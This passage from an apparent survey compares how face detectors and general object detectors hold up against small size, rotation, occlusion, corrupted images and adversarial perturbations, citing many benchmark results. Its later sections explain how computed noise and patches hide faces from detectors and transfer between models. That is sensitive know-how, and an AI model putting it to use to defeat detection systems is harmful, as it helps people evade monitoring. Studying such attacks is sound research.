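On photographs like those in WIDER FACE, today's face detectors lose less accuracy on small faces than general detectors lose on small objects in COCO. It is unknown how much of that advantage would remain if both kinds of detector had equal training and were scored with the same matching rules.

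### Angle

A head can rotate in three ways. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, pitch is a nod up or down, and roll is a tilt towards one shoulder. Roll is the simplest to simulate in a test, since rotating the whole photograph has the same effect on the face.

WIDER FACE labels a face's pose as atypical if its roll or pitch is more than 30 degrees or its yaw is more than 90 degrees, and as typical otherwise, so a face in full profile counts as typical. In the 2015 tests, on uncovered faces more than 30 pixels high, the best detector found fewer than 20% of the atypical ones. Yang, Luo and colleagues concluded that the detectors of the time could handle only heads turned away from the camera and small tilts.

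The later gains on WIDER FACE do not show whether this has changed, because the easy, medium and hard subsets mix pose with size and occlusion. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested one component designed for extreme poses. They noticed that many training faces have boxes more than twice as long in one direction as in the other, so they added elongated filters, some tall and some wide. This raised AP by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could come from a large improvement on a rare group of faces or a tiny one on all of them.

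Faces rotated in the image plane are so rare in ordinary test sets that a detector could miss all of them without anyone noticing. *Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks* (2018) notes that most faces in FDDB are upright because the photographs come from the news. The paper tests a detector designed to correct the orientation of candidate faces in stages. For these tests it uses three extra copies of FDDB, turned by 90 degrees each way and by 180 degrees, and 987 rotated faces found by hand in 370 WIDER FACE test images. The search was not meant to find every rotated face, but the WIDER FACE test set contains roughly 194,000 faces, so a detector that missed all 987 would lose about half a percentage point of recall.

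A detector can therefore score high on WIDER FACE and still fail on almost all strongly tilted heads. There is some reason to expect this, since the detectors described in the previous section were trained on unrotated photographs. *InfantFace* rotated its training images at random, by up to 90 degrees either way, to allow for tilted heads and cameras. It also changed the images' size, colour and perspective and did not score tilted heads separately, so the effect of the rotation is unknown.

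Turning the head sideways (yaw) also hides part of the face. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2020) lists non-frontal pose as "self-occlusion", alongside sunglasses, scarves and hands. Detecting a profile from one eye, half a nose and an ear may take the same ability as detecting a face behind a scarf. If so, tests on covered faces provide some evidence of how well a detector handles yaw, but none for roll, which hides no part of the face.

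There is even less evidence on angle for general detectors. COCO's standard scores are broken down by object size but not by angle, and its categories have no common upright position, since a bottle or a dog may be standing or lying down. Of the three parts of Yang, Wei and colleagues' claim, the one about angle has the least evidence. These tests don't show that face detectors tolerate rotation better than general detectors do, and the older results suggest that face detectors tolerated it badly.

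### Covered faces

In the 2015 tests, occlusion lowered accuracy about as much as small size did. For faces at least 30 pixels high, the best AP was 26.5% on partially occluded faces (up to 30% of the face hidden) and 14.4% on heavily occluded ones. Faceness and DPM, which detect parts of a face, did better than the two detectors that detect the face as a whole.

Hiding less than a third of a face lowers AP by a surprising amount, and the way AP is calculated may explain part of the drop. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 false boxes on a set of photographs and finds 80% of the faces, whether covered or not. If there are 10,000 uncovered faces, its precision on them is 8,000 / 9,000, or 89%. If there are 500 covered faces and the same 1,000 false boxes count against them, its precision is 400 / 1,400, or 29%. Its AP will be far lower on the covered faces, even though it finds the same share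 of both groups. AP can therefore exaggerate how hard rare kinds of faces are to detect, and recall at a fixed number of false boxes is a safer measure.

The main test for covered faces since then has been MAFA, whose 30,811 images cover 60 kinds of occlusion from daily life. In the test portion, 6,354 faces are masked and 996 are not. Another 2,683 are marked as ignored because they are blurred, deformed or smaller than 32 pixels. Zhang, Chi and colleagues compared published results on the test portion with their own:

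| Detector | AP, masked faces only | AP, masked and unmasked faces |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | not given | 60.8% |
| LLE-CNNs, published with MAFA | not given | 76.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76.5% | 88.3% |
| AOFD | 83.5% | 91.9% |
| SFDet | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 96.2% | 95.7% |

Scores in the column for masked faces may not be directly comparable. *Adversarial Occlusion-aware Face Detection* (2017), which introduced AOFD, explains that when only masked faces count as targets, a correct box on an unmasked or unlabelled face counts as a false positive. Under that rule, a detector that found all 7,350 faces, 6,354 of them masked, and ranked them at random would have a precision of about 86%. Unmasked faces usually get higher scores than masked ones, which would lower the result further. A score of 96.2% is hard to reach this way, so Zhang, Chi and colleagues probably did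 not count boxes on unmasked faces as errors. Part of the jump from 83.5% to the scores in the nineties may therefore come from a difference in how errors were counted.

The last column avoids this problem and gives a firm lower bound on recall, because AP cannot exceed a detector's highest recall. With an AP of 95.7%, Zhang, Chi and colleagues' detector must have found at least 95.7% of the 7,350 faces at some threshold, missing at most 316. Even if all the missed faces wore masks, it found at least 95% of the masked ones. It was trained only on WIDER FACE, with no images from MAFA. Tolerance of occlusion is well established for masked faces of at least 32 pixels in internet photographs.

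Zeng and colleagues observe that most detectors designed for covered faces report results on MAFA while general face detectors do not, so comparing the two groups is not "a level playing field". Three years later, *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection* (2023) reported no known earlier survey of how accurately standard face detectors find masked faces, and used a new test set built from WIDER FACE images.

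Anyone drawing a box around a covered face also has to guess where the hidden part ends. In Gurkan and Suchow's experiment, people agreed least on women wearing burkas, where the average IoU with the median box was 0.51. Some people drew the box around the visible part and others around the whole face as they imagined it. If a surgical mask hides the lower half of a face, a box around the visible half has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with a box around the whole face, and just passes the 0.5 threshold. If the mask covers 60% of the face, the IoU is 0.4, and the detector is scored as having missed the face and drawn a false box, even though it found the face. Tests of occlusion at an IoU of 0.5 therefore measure how well a detector guesses the hidden outline as well as whether it finds the face.

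### Covered objects

COCO's annotators outlined only the visible part of each object, so a general detector does not have to guess the rest. The standard scores have no levels of occlusion. Wei, Wang and Bhalerao (2024), in *COCO-OLAC*, added them by estimating by eye how much of each object is hidden. They sorted COCO's 5,000 validation images by the most heavily covered object in each: none hidden, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. They then ran published models that outline each object pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it. For two of them, they report the AP of the outlines:

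| Model | No object covered | Up to half | More than half | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 56.5% | 45.1% | 35.8% | 63% |
| Mask DINO | 56.4% | 47.2% | 38.8% | 69% |

Both models lose roughly a third of their score between the first column and the third, but not all of that loss comes from occlusion. One heavily covered object, such as a cup, puts every object in the image in the last group, and a cluttered image is more likely to contain one. The images with heavy occlusion also seem to be harder in general. Mask2Former's combined score for finding and outlining fell from 64.4% to 51.3% on countable objects, but it also fell from 45.8% to 39.7% on background areas such as sky or grass.

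Pathak and colleagues found more direct evidence that the number of objects matters. When they reduced the detail in COCO images, the share of AP that detectors kept fell once an image had more than about three objects, and stopped falling at around ten. How much the objects' boxes overlapped made hardly any difference, which they call counter-intuitive. They measured how occlusion changes a detector's sensitivity to lost detail, not how much occlusion itself reduces accuracy, but their results suggest that some of the loss Wei and colleagues measured comes from crowding.

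*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) used a simulator to control occlusion precisely. Each scene had a soup can, milk carton or tin of tomato sauce on a table, with other food items between it and the camera. The target counted as visible if at least 40 of its pixels showed in a 224 by 224 image. The detector was Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary model that received the target's name.

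| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes where the target is visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Detector's average confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes where confidence passes the threshold | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

The detector's confidence did not fall when the target disappeared, because it had found similar items nearby. Even with the target in full view, only 29% of the confident boxes were on it, and under the heaviest occlusion none were. Another detector, OWLv2, lowered its confidence from 0.12 to 0.04 but also stopped locating the target. In a later test on real video, a frame counted as occluded if the visible area of the tracked object fell below 30% of its usual value. Grounding DINO reported a detection in 99% of these frames, and 94% of those detections were not on the tracked object.

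Face detectors can fail this way too. In a crowd, a detector may report ten faces with high confidence and miss an eleventh behind someone's shoulder, and neither the scores nor the number of detections will show that a face is missing. A system that only checks whether some face was found in each frame will also overlook it. Occlusion tests therefore have to match detected boxes to particular faces.

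Tests on covered objects best support the claim about face detectors. A modern face detector finds at least 95% of the masked faces in MAFA, while general models lose about a third of their AP on images with a heavily covered object. But masks are an easier kind of occlusion. They cover the same part of every face and usually leave the eyes visible, and masked faces seldom appear in crowds, whereas anything can cover the objects in COCO, from any side. MAFA also excludes small faces and uses a single, loose matching threshold. The difference between the two results is too large to dismiss, but nobody knows how much of it is due to the faces.

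### Cameras in unusual places

The most serious failures occur when faces are occluded and seen from angles unlike those in ordinary photographs. *DisguisOR* (Bastian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of animal surgery from four cameras in one operating room. The goal was to hide everyone's identity, which requires finding every face in every view. Two cameras had fairly ordinary views, while the other two filmed from unusual angles, with lamps and equipment often in the way. The researchers annotated 4,913 faces in the style of WIDER FACE, in scenes grouped into three levels of difficulty, and counted a detection as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.4.

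In the hardest scene, the staff wore caps and gowns as well as masks. From one of the awkward cameras, DSFD, trained on WIDER FACE, found 16.9% of the faces. After further training on 20,000 unlabelled images from the operating room, it found 52.8%. The researchers' own method found 97.8%. It finds each person's joints in all four views, combines them into a three-dimensional figure, and works out where the face must appear in each image. The joint-finding model was trained on COCO, so a method based on general images of people found faces that a face detector missed. However, the method also used depth sensors and three other cameras, so the comparison is not equal.

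Masks alone do not explain the failure. In the easiest scene, where everyone wore a mask but few things blocked the view, DSFD did about as well as the body-based method. In the ordinary views it was generally slightly better. The low figure came from combining a high camera, lamps in the way, and caps that hid the forehead above the mask. Bastian and colleagues did not vary these separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

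Bastian and colleagues also counted how often a method found a person's face in every view where it was at least partly visible. This is stricter than ordinary recall, because a single miss exposes the person. On this measure, the body-based method beat DSFD by 10 points in the medium scene and 11 in the hard one. The further training helped DSFD in the medium scene but made it worse in the hard one. They suggest that the training may have failed there because it learns from the detector's own confident detections, which were rare on the hardest faces.

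Cameras on workers' hats produce similar failures. The previous section described how Hughes and colleagues compared RetinaFace with a detector trained on such video, with both set to one false detection in five frames. For the published dataset, Hughes and colleagues used a stricter setting of one false detection in 20 frames, because a false detection blurs part of the scene and often the hands, which are what the dataset is for. The share of faces found at that setting was:

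| Faces | RetinaFace | Detector trained on hat video |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,336 test faces | 25.1% | 77.3% |
| 24 to 32 pixels | 1.4% | 51.1% |
| Outer quarter of the image | 15.8% | 71.2% |
| One pair of fisheye cameras | 1.7% | 78.9% |

A stricter setting lowers both detectors' recall. RetinaFace's recall on small faces was already low, and it fell from 6.5% to 1.4%. Loose or badly placed boxes don't explain the low recall, because these figures count a hit at an IoU of 0.3, and raising the limit to 0.5 lowers RetinaFace's recall on all faces only from 25.1% to 24.6%. RetinaFace either missed the other faces entirely or scored them below the threshold. On the hard subset of WIDER FACE, by contrast, it has an AP above 90%, even though that subset includes faces much smaller than 24 pixels.

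The fall was smaller in the hospital videos of newborns, whose faces are often partly covered by feeding tubes, tape and goggles. At an IoU of 0.5, DSFD had an AP of 85% and MTCNN 54%. The researchers' detector, a general model trained on COCO and then on millions of face images, scored 87%. Further training on 1,026 frames from the hospital raised its score to 96%, and its stricter average from 40% to 67%. Training for one hospital may not carry over to another. *InfantFace* cites an earlier detector for newborns whose accuracy fell from 99% to 62.7% on 14 infants from a separate dataset.

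Failures of this size are consistent with the results on WIDER FACE and MAFA, but those results apply only to ordinary photographs, taken at about eye level with ordinary lenses. Even in such photographs, an unusual face can be enough to cause an error. Gurkan and Suchow tested nine detectors, including commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on 1,000 sharp photographs with little variation in pose and no occlusion apart from some clothing. They report that the detectors generalised poorly to these photographs. The old Viola–Jones detector found 34% of the faces, while human annotators reached 95%.

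### Both kinds of detector on the same images

Only a few studies have run face detectors and general detectors on the same images. *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) tested two face detectors, RetinaFace and MTCNN, and YOLOv9, a general detector set to report people, on images from WIDER FACE and from Open Images, a large general dataset. It compared the number of detections with the true number of faces. The errors fluctuated for images with up to six faces, but beyond that the average error grew with the number of faces for every detector on both datasets.

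Crowds still affected RetinaFace and MTCNN, even though both specialise in faces. But the study compares counts, in which a missed face and a false detection cancel out. YOLOv9 also counts people who have turned their backs, and a crowd both makes faces smaller and covers more of them. The result therefore cannot show which kind of detector is affected more by small faces or by occlusion.

Pathak and colleagues tested GLIP, a general open-vocabulary detector, on WIDER FACE without training it on that dataset. It scored an AP of 26.5% at an IoU of 0.5, and 12.0% by COCO's strict average. A small add-on, trained on captioned photographs, raised these scores to 28.7% and 13.2%. Face detectors trained on WIDER FACE score above 90% on the same dataset, although the scoring may differ in detail.

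That gap is large, but it reflects overall skill at finding faces. A detector may be poor at finding faces of every kind and still lose only a small share of its score when the faces get harder. To measure that loss for GLIP, Pathak and colleagues would have needed its scores on the easy and hard faces separately.

No published test appears to shrink, rotate and cover faces and other objects by the same measured amounts and score a face detector and a general detector by the same rule. The closest evidence favours face detectors on size and masks, but doesn't cover angle. It comes from pairs of studies that differ in their images, matching thresholds and model training, and any of these differences could account for part of the advantage.

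## Random noise and adversarial perturbations

Size, angle and occlusion affect how much of a face is visible. Natural corruptions and adversarial perturbations instead alter the pixels of a fully visible face, and the two can have very different effects at similar strength. This section covers changes spread over the image, and the next covers visible patches.

### Corrupted photographs of faces

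*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, by Dooley, Wei and colleagues, tests three commercial services, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. It uses 66,662 images from four datasets. Adience and UTKFace mostly show one face per image, and MIAP contains everyday scenes, some with several people. Casual Conversations consists of videos of actors, and the researchers took one frame from each video. They applied each of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions to every image at five levels of severity, which made 75 corrupted copies per image and 5,066,312 images in total, including the originals.

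The researchers used each detector's own boxes on the original image as ground truth. They averaged AP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a corruption could lower a detector's score just by shifting its box.

They concluded that the detectors "generally perform poorly on this task". The commercial services as a group did better than the academic detectors on every dataset, although MogFace beat all three services on UTKFace. The most harmful corruption depended more on the dataset than on the detector:

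| Dataset | Least harmful corruption | Most harmful corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | Brightness (5 of 6 detectors) | Impulse or shot noise (5 of 6) |
| Casual Conversations | Glass blur (6 of 6) | Zoom blur (6 of 6) |
| MIAP | Brightness (4 of 6) | Zoom blur (6 of 6) |
| UTKFace | Brightness (5 of 6) | Elastic distortion (4 of 6) |

Impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image, and shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene. Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions, which can move the outline of a face. Some of the loss on UTKFace may therefore come from shifted boxes rather than missed faces.

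Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, had already tested the three commercial services with a simpler measure that ignores shifted boxes. They counted one error whenever a service reported a different number of faces in the corrupted copy than in the original. They put the error rate on clean images at far below 1%. On corrupted images, the lowest average for any service on any dataset was 7%. On Casual Conversations, Amazon's service gave a different number of faces for 29% of the images with Gaussian noise, a fine random grain, and 43% of those with zoom blur, so zoom blur changes the number of faces detected as well as moving boxes.

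To check how many errors such counts miss, Dooley and colleagues drew boxes by hand on 772 of the images and compared the count errors with precision at an IoU of 0.5. The correlation was 0.91, so the count is a reasonable substitute for precision on these images, most of which show few faces.

They also compared error rates between groups of people, averaged over the three services and all the corruptions:

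| Dataset | Group with fewer errors | Group with more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | Bright light, 7.8% | Dim light, 12.5% |
| Casual Conversations | Lighter skin, 8.5% | Darker skin, 9.7% |
| Casual Conversations | Feminine appearance, 8.9% | Masculine appearance, 9.6% |
| MIAP | Feminine appearance, 13.7% | Masculine appearance, 15.4% |
| Adience | Feminine appearance, 18.8% | Masculine appearance, 19.8% |

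Lighting made the largest difference, with 60% more errors in dim light than in bright. On Adience, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest.

The larger test with six detectors had similar results. Every detector was less stable on darker-skinned people, and every one except YOLO5Face was less stable in dim light. The detectors always did worse on the oldest group than on the middle-aged one. In 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, corruption affected people of masculine appearance more, which surprised the researchers because earlier audits of face recognition had found a bias against women. They suggest that longer hair may make a woman's head take up more of the image, but they had no data to test this. The gaps between groups were about as large for the academic detectors, whose designers had not addressed fairness, as for the commercial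 services.

Dooley and colleagues also compared their 2021 results with those of Hendrycks and Dietterich, who had tested models that classify photographs of all kinds. Blurs and digital corruptions such as pixelation harmed those models most, while noise, zoom blur and weather harmed face detection most. The difference could come from the faces, from the task (detection rather than classification), or from hidden steps inside the commercial services. Google's service, for example, was less affected by noise than the other two, and Dooley and colleagues suspect that it cleans up the image first.

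### General detectors on corrupted photographs

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three datasets of objects and averaged AP over all corruptions and levels. The figures below are for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them:

| Dataset | AP on clean images | AP on corrupted images | Share kept |
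|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5% | 48.6% | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33% |

PASCAL VOC images are fairly simple, and Cityscapes consists of street scenes with many small objects. RetinaNet also kept half of its AP on COCO.

The backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features, made the most difference on corrupted images. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone, its AP on COCO rose by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. A more elaborate method of classifying the proposed regions raised clean AP by 4.1 points but corrupted AP by only 1.9, because the later stages depend on features that noise has already damaged.

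General detectors have improved greatly since 2019, but corruption still harms the newer ones. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on corrupted COCO images, and all four lost accuracy steadily as the corruption grew more severe. Pathak and colleagues tested open-vocabulary detectors on pixelated COCO images and found that the share of AP they kept varied widely. The largest version of GLEE fell from 61.7% to 51.8%, keeping 84% of its AP, while the largest YOLO-World fell from 47.5% to 12.6%, keeping 27%. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares, even when the rest of their design and their training data differed.

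The largest test of this kind is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 general detectors. It records each detector's worst result over 23 corruptions at the middle level of severity. Eight of the corruptions use estimated depth to make effects such as fog and camera movement more realistic. All the detectors had very low worst results because they failed almost completely under a few corruptions, mainly depth-based fog and motion blur.

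On these figures, face detectors seem to cope much better than general detectors. The commercial services changed their face count on roughly 9% to 20% of corrupted images, depending on the dataset, while Faster R-CNN lost half its AP on COCO. But a face count ignores the position and score of each box, and COCO's AP depends on both. The images also differ, because a portrait in Adience or UTKFace shows one large object alone, which was the easiest case for Pathak and colleagues' general detectors too. None of these studies ran a face detector and a general detector on the same corrupted images, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the detectors themselves.

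### Why computed noise is stronger

A simple model of a detector explains why a computed change can do so much more than a random one. Suppose the detector calculates a face's score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The inputs x are the pixel values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every weight be either +w or −w. Every input then changes by the same small amount ε, some up and some down.

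If the directions are random, each input moves the score by +wε or −wε with equal chance. Most of these movements cancel. The total change has an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of √n · wε.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower each input that has a positive weight and raise each input that has a negative one. Every change then lowers the score, by n · wε in total. The effect is n/√n = √n times as large as that of random noise, although no pixel has changed by more.

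A colour image of a face measuring 64 by 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 inputs, so the ratio is about 111. A face of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 inputs, so the ratio is about 28. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and few people would notice a change of 2. To match the effect of an adversarial change of that size, random noise would typically have to change every value by about 222 on the larger face, which would destroy the photograph, and by about 55 on the smaller one, which would add very heavy grain. Random noise lowers the score by at least four times its typical effect only about once in 32,000 tries.

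This argument goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who, as Yang, Wiliem and colleagues recount in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, attributed the weakness of neural networks to their largely linear behaviour. Goodfellow's team turned it into an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It is a single white-box step that moves every input by ε in the harmful direction. If L is the model's error and ∇L its gradient, the rate at which each input changes the error, the altered image is

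x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The model leaves out several things, some of which reduce the attacker's advantage. One is that real weights differ in size. In general, the computed change moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the random change moves it by ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio reaches √n only if all the weights are the same size. If only a quarter of the inputs had nonzero weights, all of the same size, the ratio for the larger face would fall from 111 to 55. The attacker must also lower the scores of many anchors at once.

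Real networks are not linear, and the best direction to change each pixel shifts as the image changes, so attackers repeat the step many times. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, running such attacks for more than ten steps made them only slightly stronger.

Hu and Ramanan showed that detectors also use the surroundings of a small face, so an attacker can alter more than the 768 values inside the box. The ratio also does not measure how far the score has to move. A large face usually starts with a higher score, so the figures of 111 and 28 do not mean that large faces are easier to hide.

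The comparison applies only to noise that changes each pixel independently. Blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together and remove the edges that a network responds to, so they can lower a score far more than random noise of the same size. This is one reason they do so much harm even though no one designs them to fool the network.

### Hiding one face

Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, attacked a Faster R-CNN face detector that they had trained on WIDER FACE. They kept the detector fixed and trained a second network, the generator, which takes a photograph and returns a faint pattern to add to it. Training penalized the generator for the size of the change and for every proposed region that the detector still classified as a face. (The published formula subtracts the face score from the background score,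 which would reward detection, so it is probably a misprint.)

The generator required full access to the detector only during training. It processed 1,000 images in 1.21 seconds, compared with 2.21 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than 6,300 seconds for the strong Carlini-Wagner attack.

The test set was 300-W, a collection made for locating facial landmarks. Bose and Aarabi used cropped versions of its 600 images, with one face in each. The number of faces that the detector found depended on its threshold:

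| Threshold | Faces found, original images | Faces found, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 599 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 597 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 593 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 563 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.50 recovered only 8 of the 600 faces, so the attack had pushed most scores far below the original threshold. Saving the altered images as JPEG files at a quality of 75, a common setting, raised the share of faces detected only from 0.5% to 5.0%.

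These faces were large and clear, and the detector found 99.5% of them before the attack. A photograph mostly filled by a single face is also the simplest case for the attacker, because there is only one face to hide.

### Hiding many faces at once

Yang, Wiliem and colleagues attacked the detector from *Finding Tiny Faces*, which has 25 separate scoring units for faces of different sizes. They began with two standard attacks that compute one pattern for the whole image. One repeats the fast gradient sign step, and the other, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that fools the detector.

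To see what happens in a crowd, they took 50 faces from WIDER FACE, shrank or enlarged each to 30 by 30 pixels, and pasted copies of it in a grid on a blank image. They then measured the share of detected faces that the attack hid:

| Faces in the image | Distance between faces | Repeated gradient sign | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 40 pixels | 34% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 80 pixels | 37.5% | 99.7% |
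| 81 | 40 pixels | 18.3% | 11.0% |

The attack hides the face every time when it stands alone, but copies of the same face on a grid interfere with one another's patterns. A face's score depends on an area of the image wider than the face, most strongly near the centre of that area, so the pattern that hides one face spills into the area that determines the next face's score and disrupts the pattern there. Spacing the faces out reduces the overlap, which helped DeepFool a great deal and the other attack only slightly. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues attribute this difference to DeepFool's sparser patterns.

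Their remedy was to compute a pattern for each face separately and crop it to the area that matters most for that face, 80 by 80 pixels for small faces and 140 by 140 for large ones. No pixel value could change by more than 20. On the grid of 81 faces, this hid more than 90% of them. They then tested it on real photographs, using all of FDDB and 1,000 images from the WIDER FACE validation set. The table gives the share of all faces that the detector found:

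| Faces | No attack | Pattern for the whole image | Separate pattern for each face |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDDB | 95.7% | 44.1% | 5.9% |
| WIDER FACE, easy | 92.4% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| WIDER FACE, medium | 90.7% | 50.7% | 31.1% |
| WIDER FACE, hard | 77.3% | 45.9% | 26.6% |

The detector still found about half of the faces after the first attack, largely because the attack was weak. A better attack removed most of this apparent robustness. The quarter to a third of WIDER FACE faces that the detector still found may likewise reflect the limits of the second attack. Any detector tested against only one attack method may also seem more robust than it is.

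The separate patterns hid 71.3% of the detected easy faces and 65.6% of the detected hard ones. The hard subset also contains the easy faces, but the small difference is not evidence that small and covered faces are much easier to hide once the detector has found them.

### Adding false faces, and attacking unseen detectors

*Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proposes an attack on face detectors to protect people from fake videos. People who make these videos first collect thousands of pictures of the person's face, usually with a face detector. The attack alters photographs and is meant to make the detector miss the real faces and collect useless crops instead. It lowers the scores of regions on faces and raises those of the background regions most likely to pass as faces.

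False boxes that rank below the correct ones barely lower AP, so the paper also uses its own score. This is the number of correct detections minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of real faces. A detector that finds every face and nothing else scores 1. A negative score means that false detections outnumber correct ones.

Researchers attacked four face detectors with VGG or ResNet backbones: two of the Faster R-CNN type, PyramidBox and S3FD. All were trained on WIDER FACE and tested on 909 photographs from the same dataset, without small, heavily covered or unusually turned faces. Random Gaussian noise lowered S3FD's score from 0.88 to 0.81 and left the other three unchanged. Adversarial noise lowered the score of the Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG backbone from 0.81 to −4.89, which means at least 4.89 false detections for every real face. Its AP fell from 99.7% to 4.2%.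 PyramidBox's score fell from 0.92 to −19.18. The altered images scored 0.96 to 0.98 against the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical images score 1.

This is the most direct comparison of random and adversarial noise on face detectors, though Li and colleagues do not state how strong their random noise was. The small effect of their random noise seems to conflict with the 29% error rate that Dooley and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. The corruption tests probably used stronger noise, since they include levels that are clearly visible.

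Li and colleagues next tested noise computed on one detector against the other three, and concluded that it can "barely extend" to them. The scores are more mixed than that:

| Noise computed on | Faster R-CNN (VGG) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet) | PyramidBox (ResNet) | S3FD (VGG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG) | −4.89 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet) | 0.66 | −7.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
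| PyramidBox (ResNet) | 0.71 | 0.74 | −19.18 | 0.78 |
| S3FD (VGG) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −9.40 |

Noise computed on S3FD lowered the other VGG detector to 0.02, at which point it detected about as many false faces as correct ones. Noise computed on either ResNet detector hardly transferred, even to the other ResNet detector.

Two changes made the noise transfer better. Li and colleagues added a little randomness to the gradient at each step, so that the result depended less on the exact weights of the detector. With this change, noise computed on a Faster R-CNN detector also worked on a version trained on additional images, whose score fell from 0.84 to −2.11 with the VGG backbone and from 0.91 to −1.85 with the ResNet one. They also computed a single pattern against all four detectors at once and tried it on three others:

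| Unseen detector | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.87 | −1.72 |
| SSH (VGG) | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| SSH (ResNet-50) | 0.94 | −0.47 |

The combined pattern was more visible, with a similarity of 0.91. The unseen detectors were also not very different from the known ones, since they used the same two families of backbone. But an attacker in 2019 could have guessed that without seeing them, because so many face detectors had the same parts. Li and colleagues surveyed 29 leading methods on WIDER FACE and found that the 23 with the best results shared two basic designs and those same backbones.

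JPEG compression also weakened the noise's effect, and a strong blur, with a standard deviation above 2 pixels, removed nearly all of it. Websites often compress or resize uploaded photographs, so a pattern that works on the original file may not work on the published copy.

### The same kind of attack on general detectors

Computed noise also sharply lowers the accuracy of general detectors. In tests for *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack lowered the AP of a Faster R-CNN from 30.2% to 0.18%. The same altered images lowered the AP of Mask R-CNN, a related model that outlines objects, from 19.8% to 1.5%. Attacks transferred less well between models of different design, and the backbone mattered most, as the results for the two VGG face detectors would suggest.

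*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports higher transfer. Its attack succeeded 93.25% of the time on detectors that score boxes in one pass and 92.47% on those that propose regions first. Images altered to fool YOLOv8x also fooled Faster R-CNN 80% of the time, RetinaNet 84% and a detector with a Swin Transformer backbone 74%. Dense Adversary Generation, an attack from 2017, reached 16% in the same test. Current attacks may therefore transfer to face detectors better than the weak transfer Li and colleagues measured in 2019 suggests.

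*SemSegBench & DetecBench* applied two standard repeated-gradient attacks to its general detectors, with up to 20 steps and changes of no more than 8 out of 255 per pixel value. Detectors that were more robust to corruption were not more robust to these attacks. Blur and fog made one detector, Deformable DETR, miss most objects, while the attack made it report objects that were not there, much as Li and colleagues' noise filled photographs with false faces.

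Attacks that bring both kinds of detector close to zero AP do not help rank them. An intermediate result from Yang, Wiliem and colleagues is more informative. Besides the face detector, they attacked a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, using 300 images with an average of 15 objects each. They attacked only its first stage, which proposes regions, and treated its original detections as correct. Under the whole-image attack, the face detector still found about half of the faces, while the general detector had an average recall of 7.9%. Cropping the pattern to the areas around the objects lowered the general detector's recall to 2.2%.

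The face detector seemed harder to attack at first, but the better attack removed much of its lead and left it finding 5.9% of the faces in FDDB. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues had predicted that it would be harder to attack because their target has 25 scoring units to suppress, which has little to do with faces. The two detectors' figures also measure different things, because the face detector's rate is a share of all real faces and the general detector's recall is relative to its own earlier output.

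## Patches that hide a face

The noise described above requires editing the image before the detector processes it. A person in front of a camera cannot do that, but can wear or hold a printed patch. The patch covers part of the face, so some of its effect is ordinary occlusion.

### One patch for every face

Yang, Wei and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering a face. They trained their detector on WIDER FACE and kept its weights fixed while they computed the patch. The patch is universal, meaning that the same square goes on every face in every photograph, including photographs not used to compute it. The noise attacks mostly needed a new pattern for each image.

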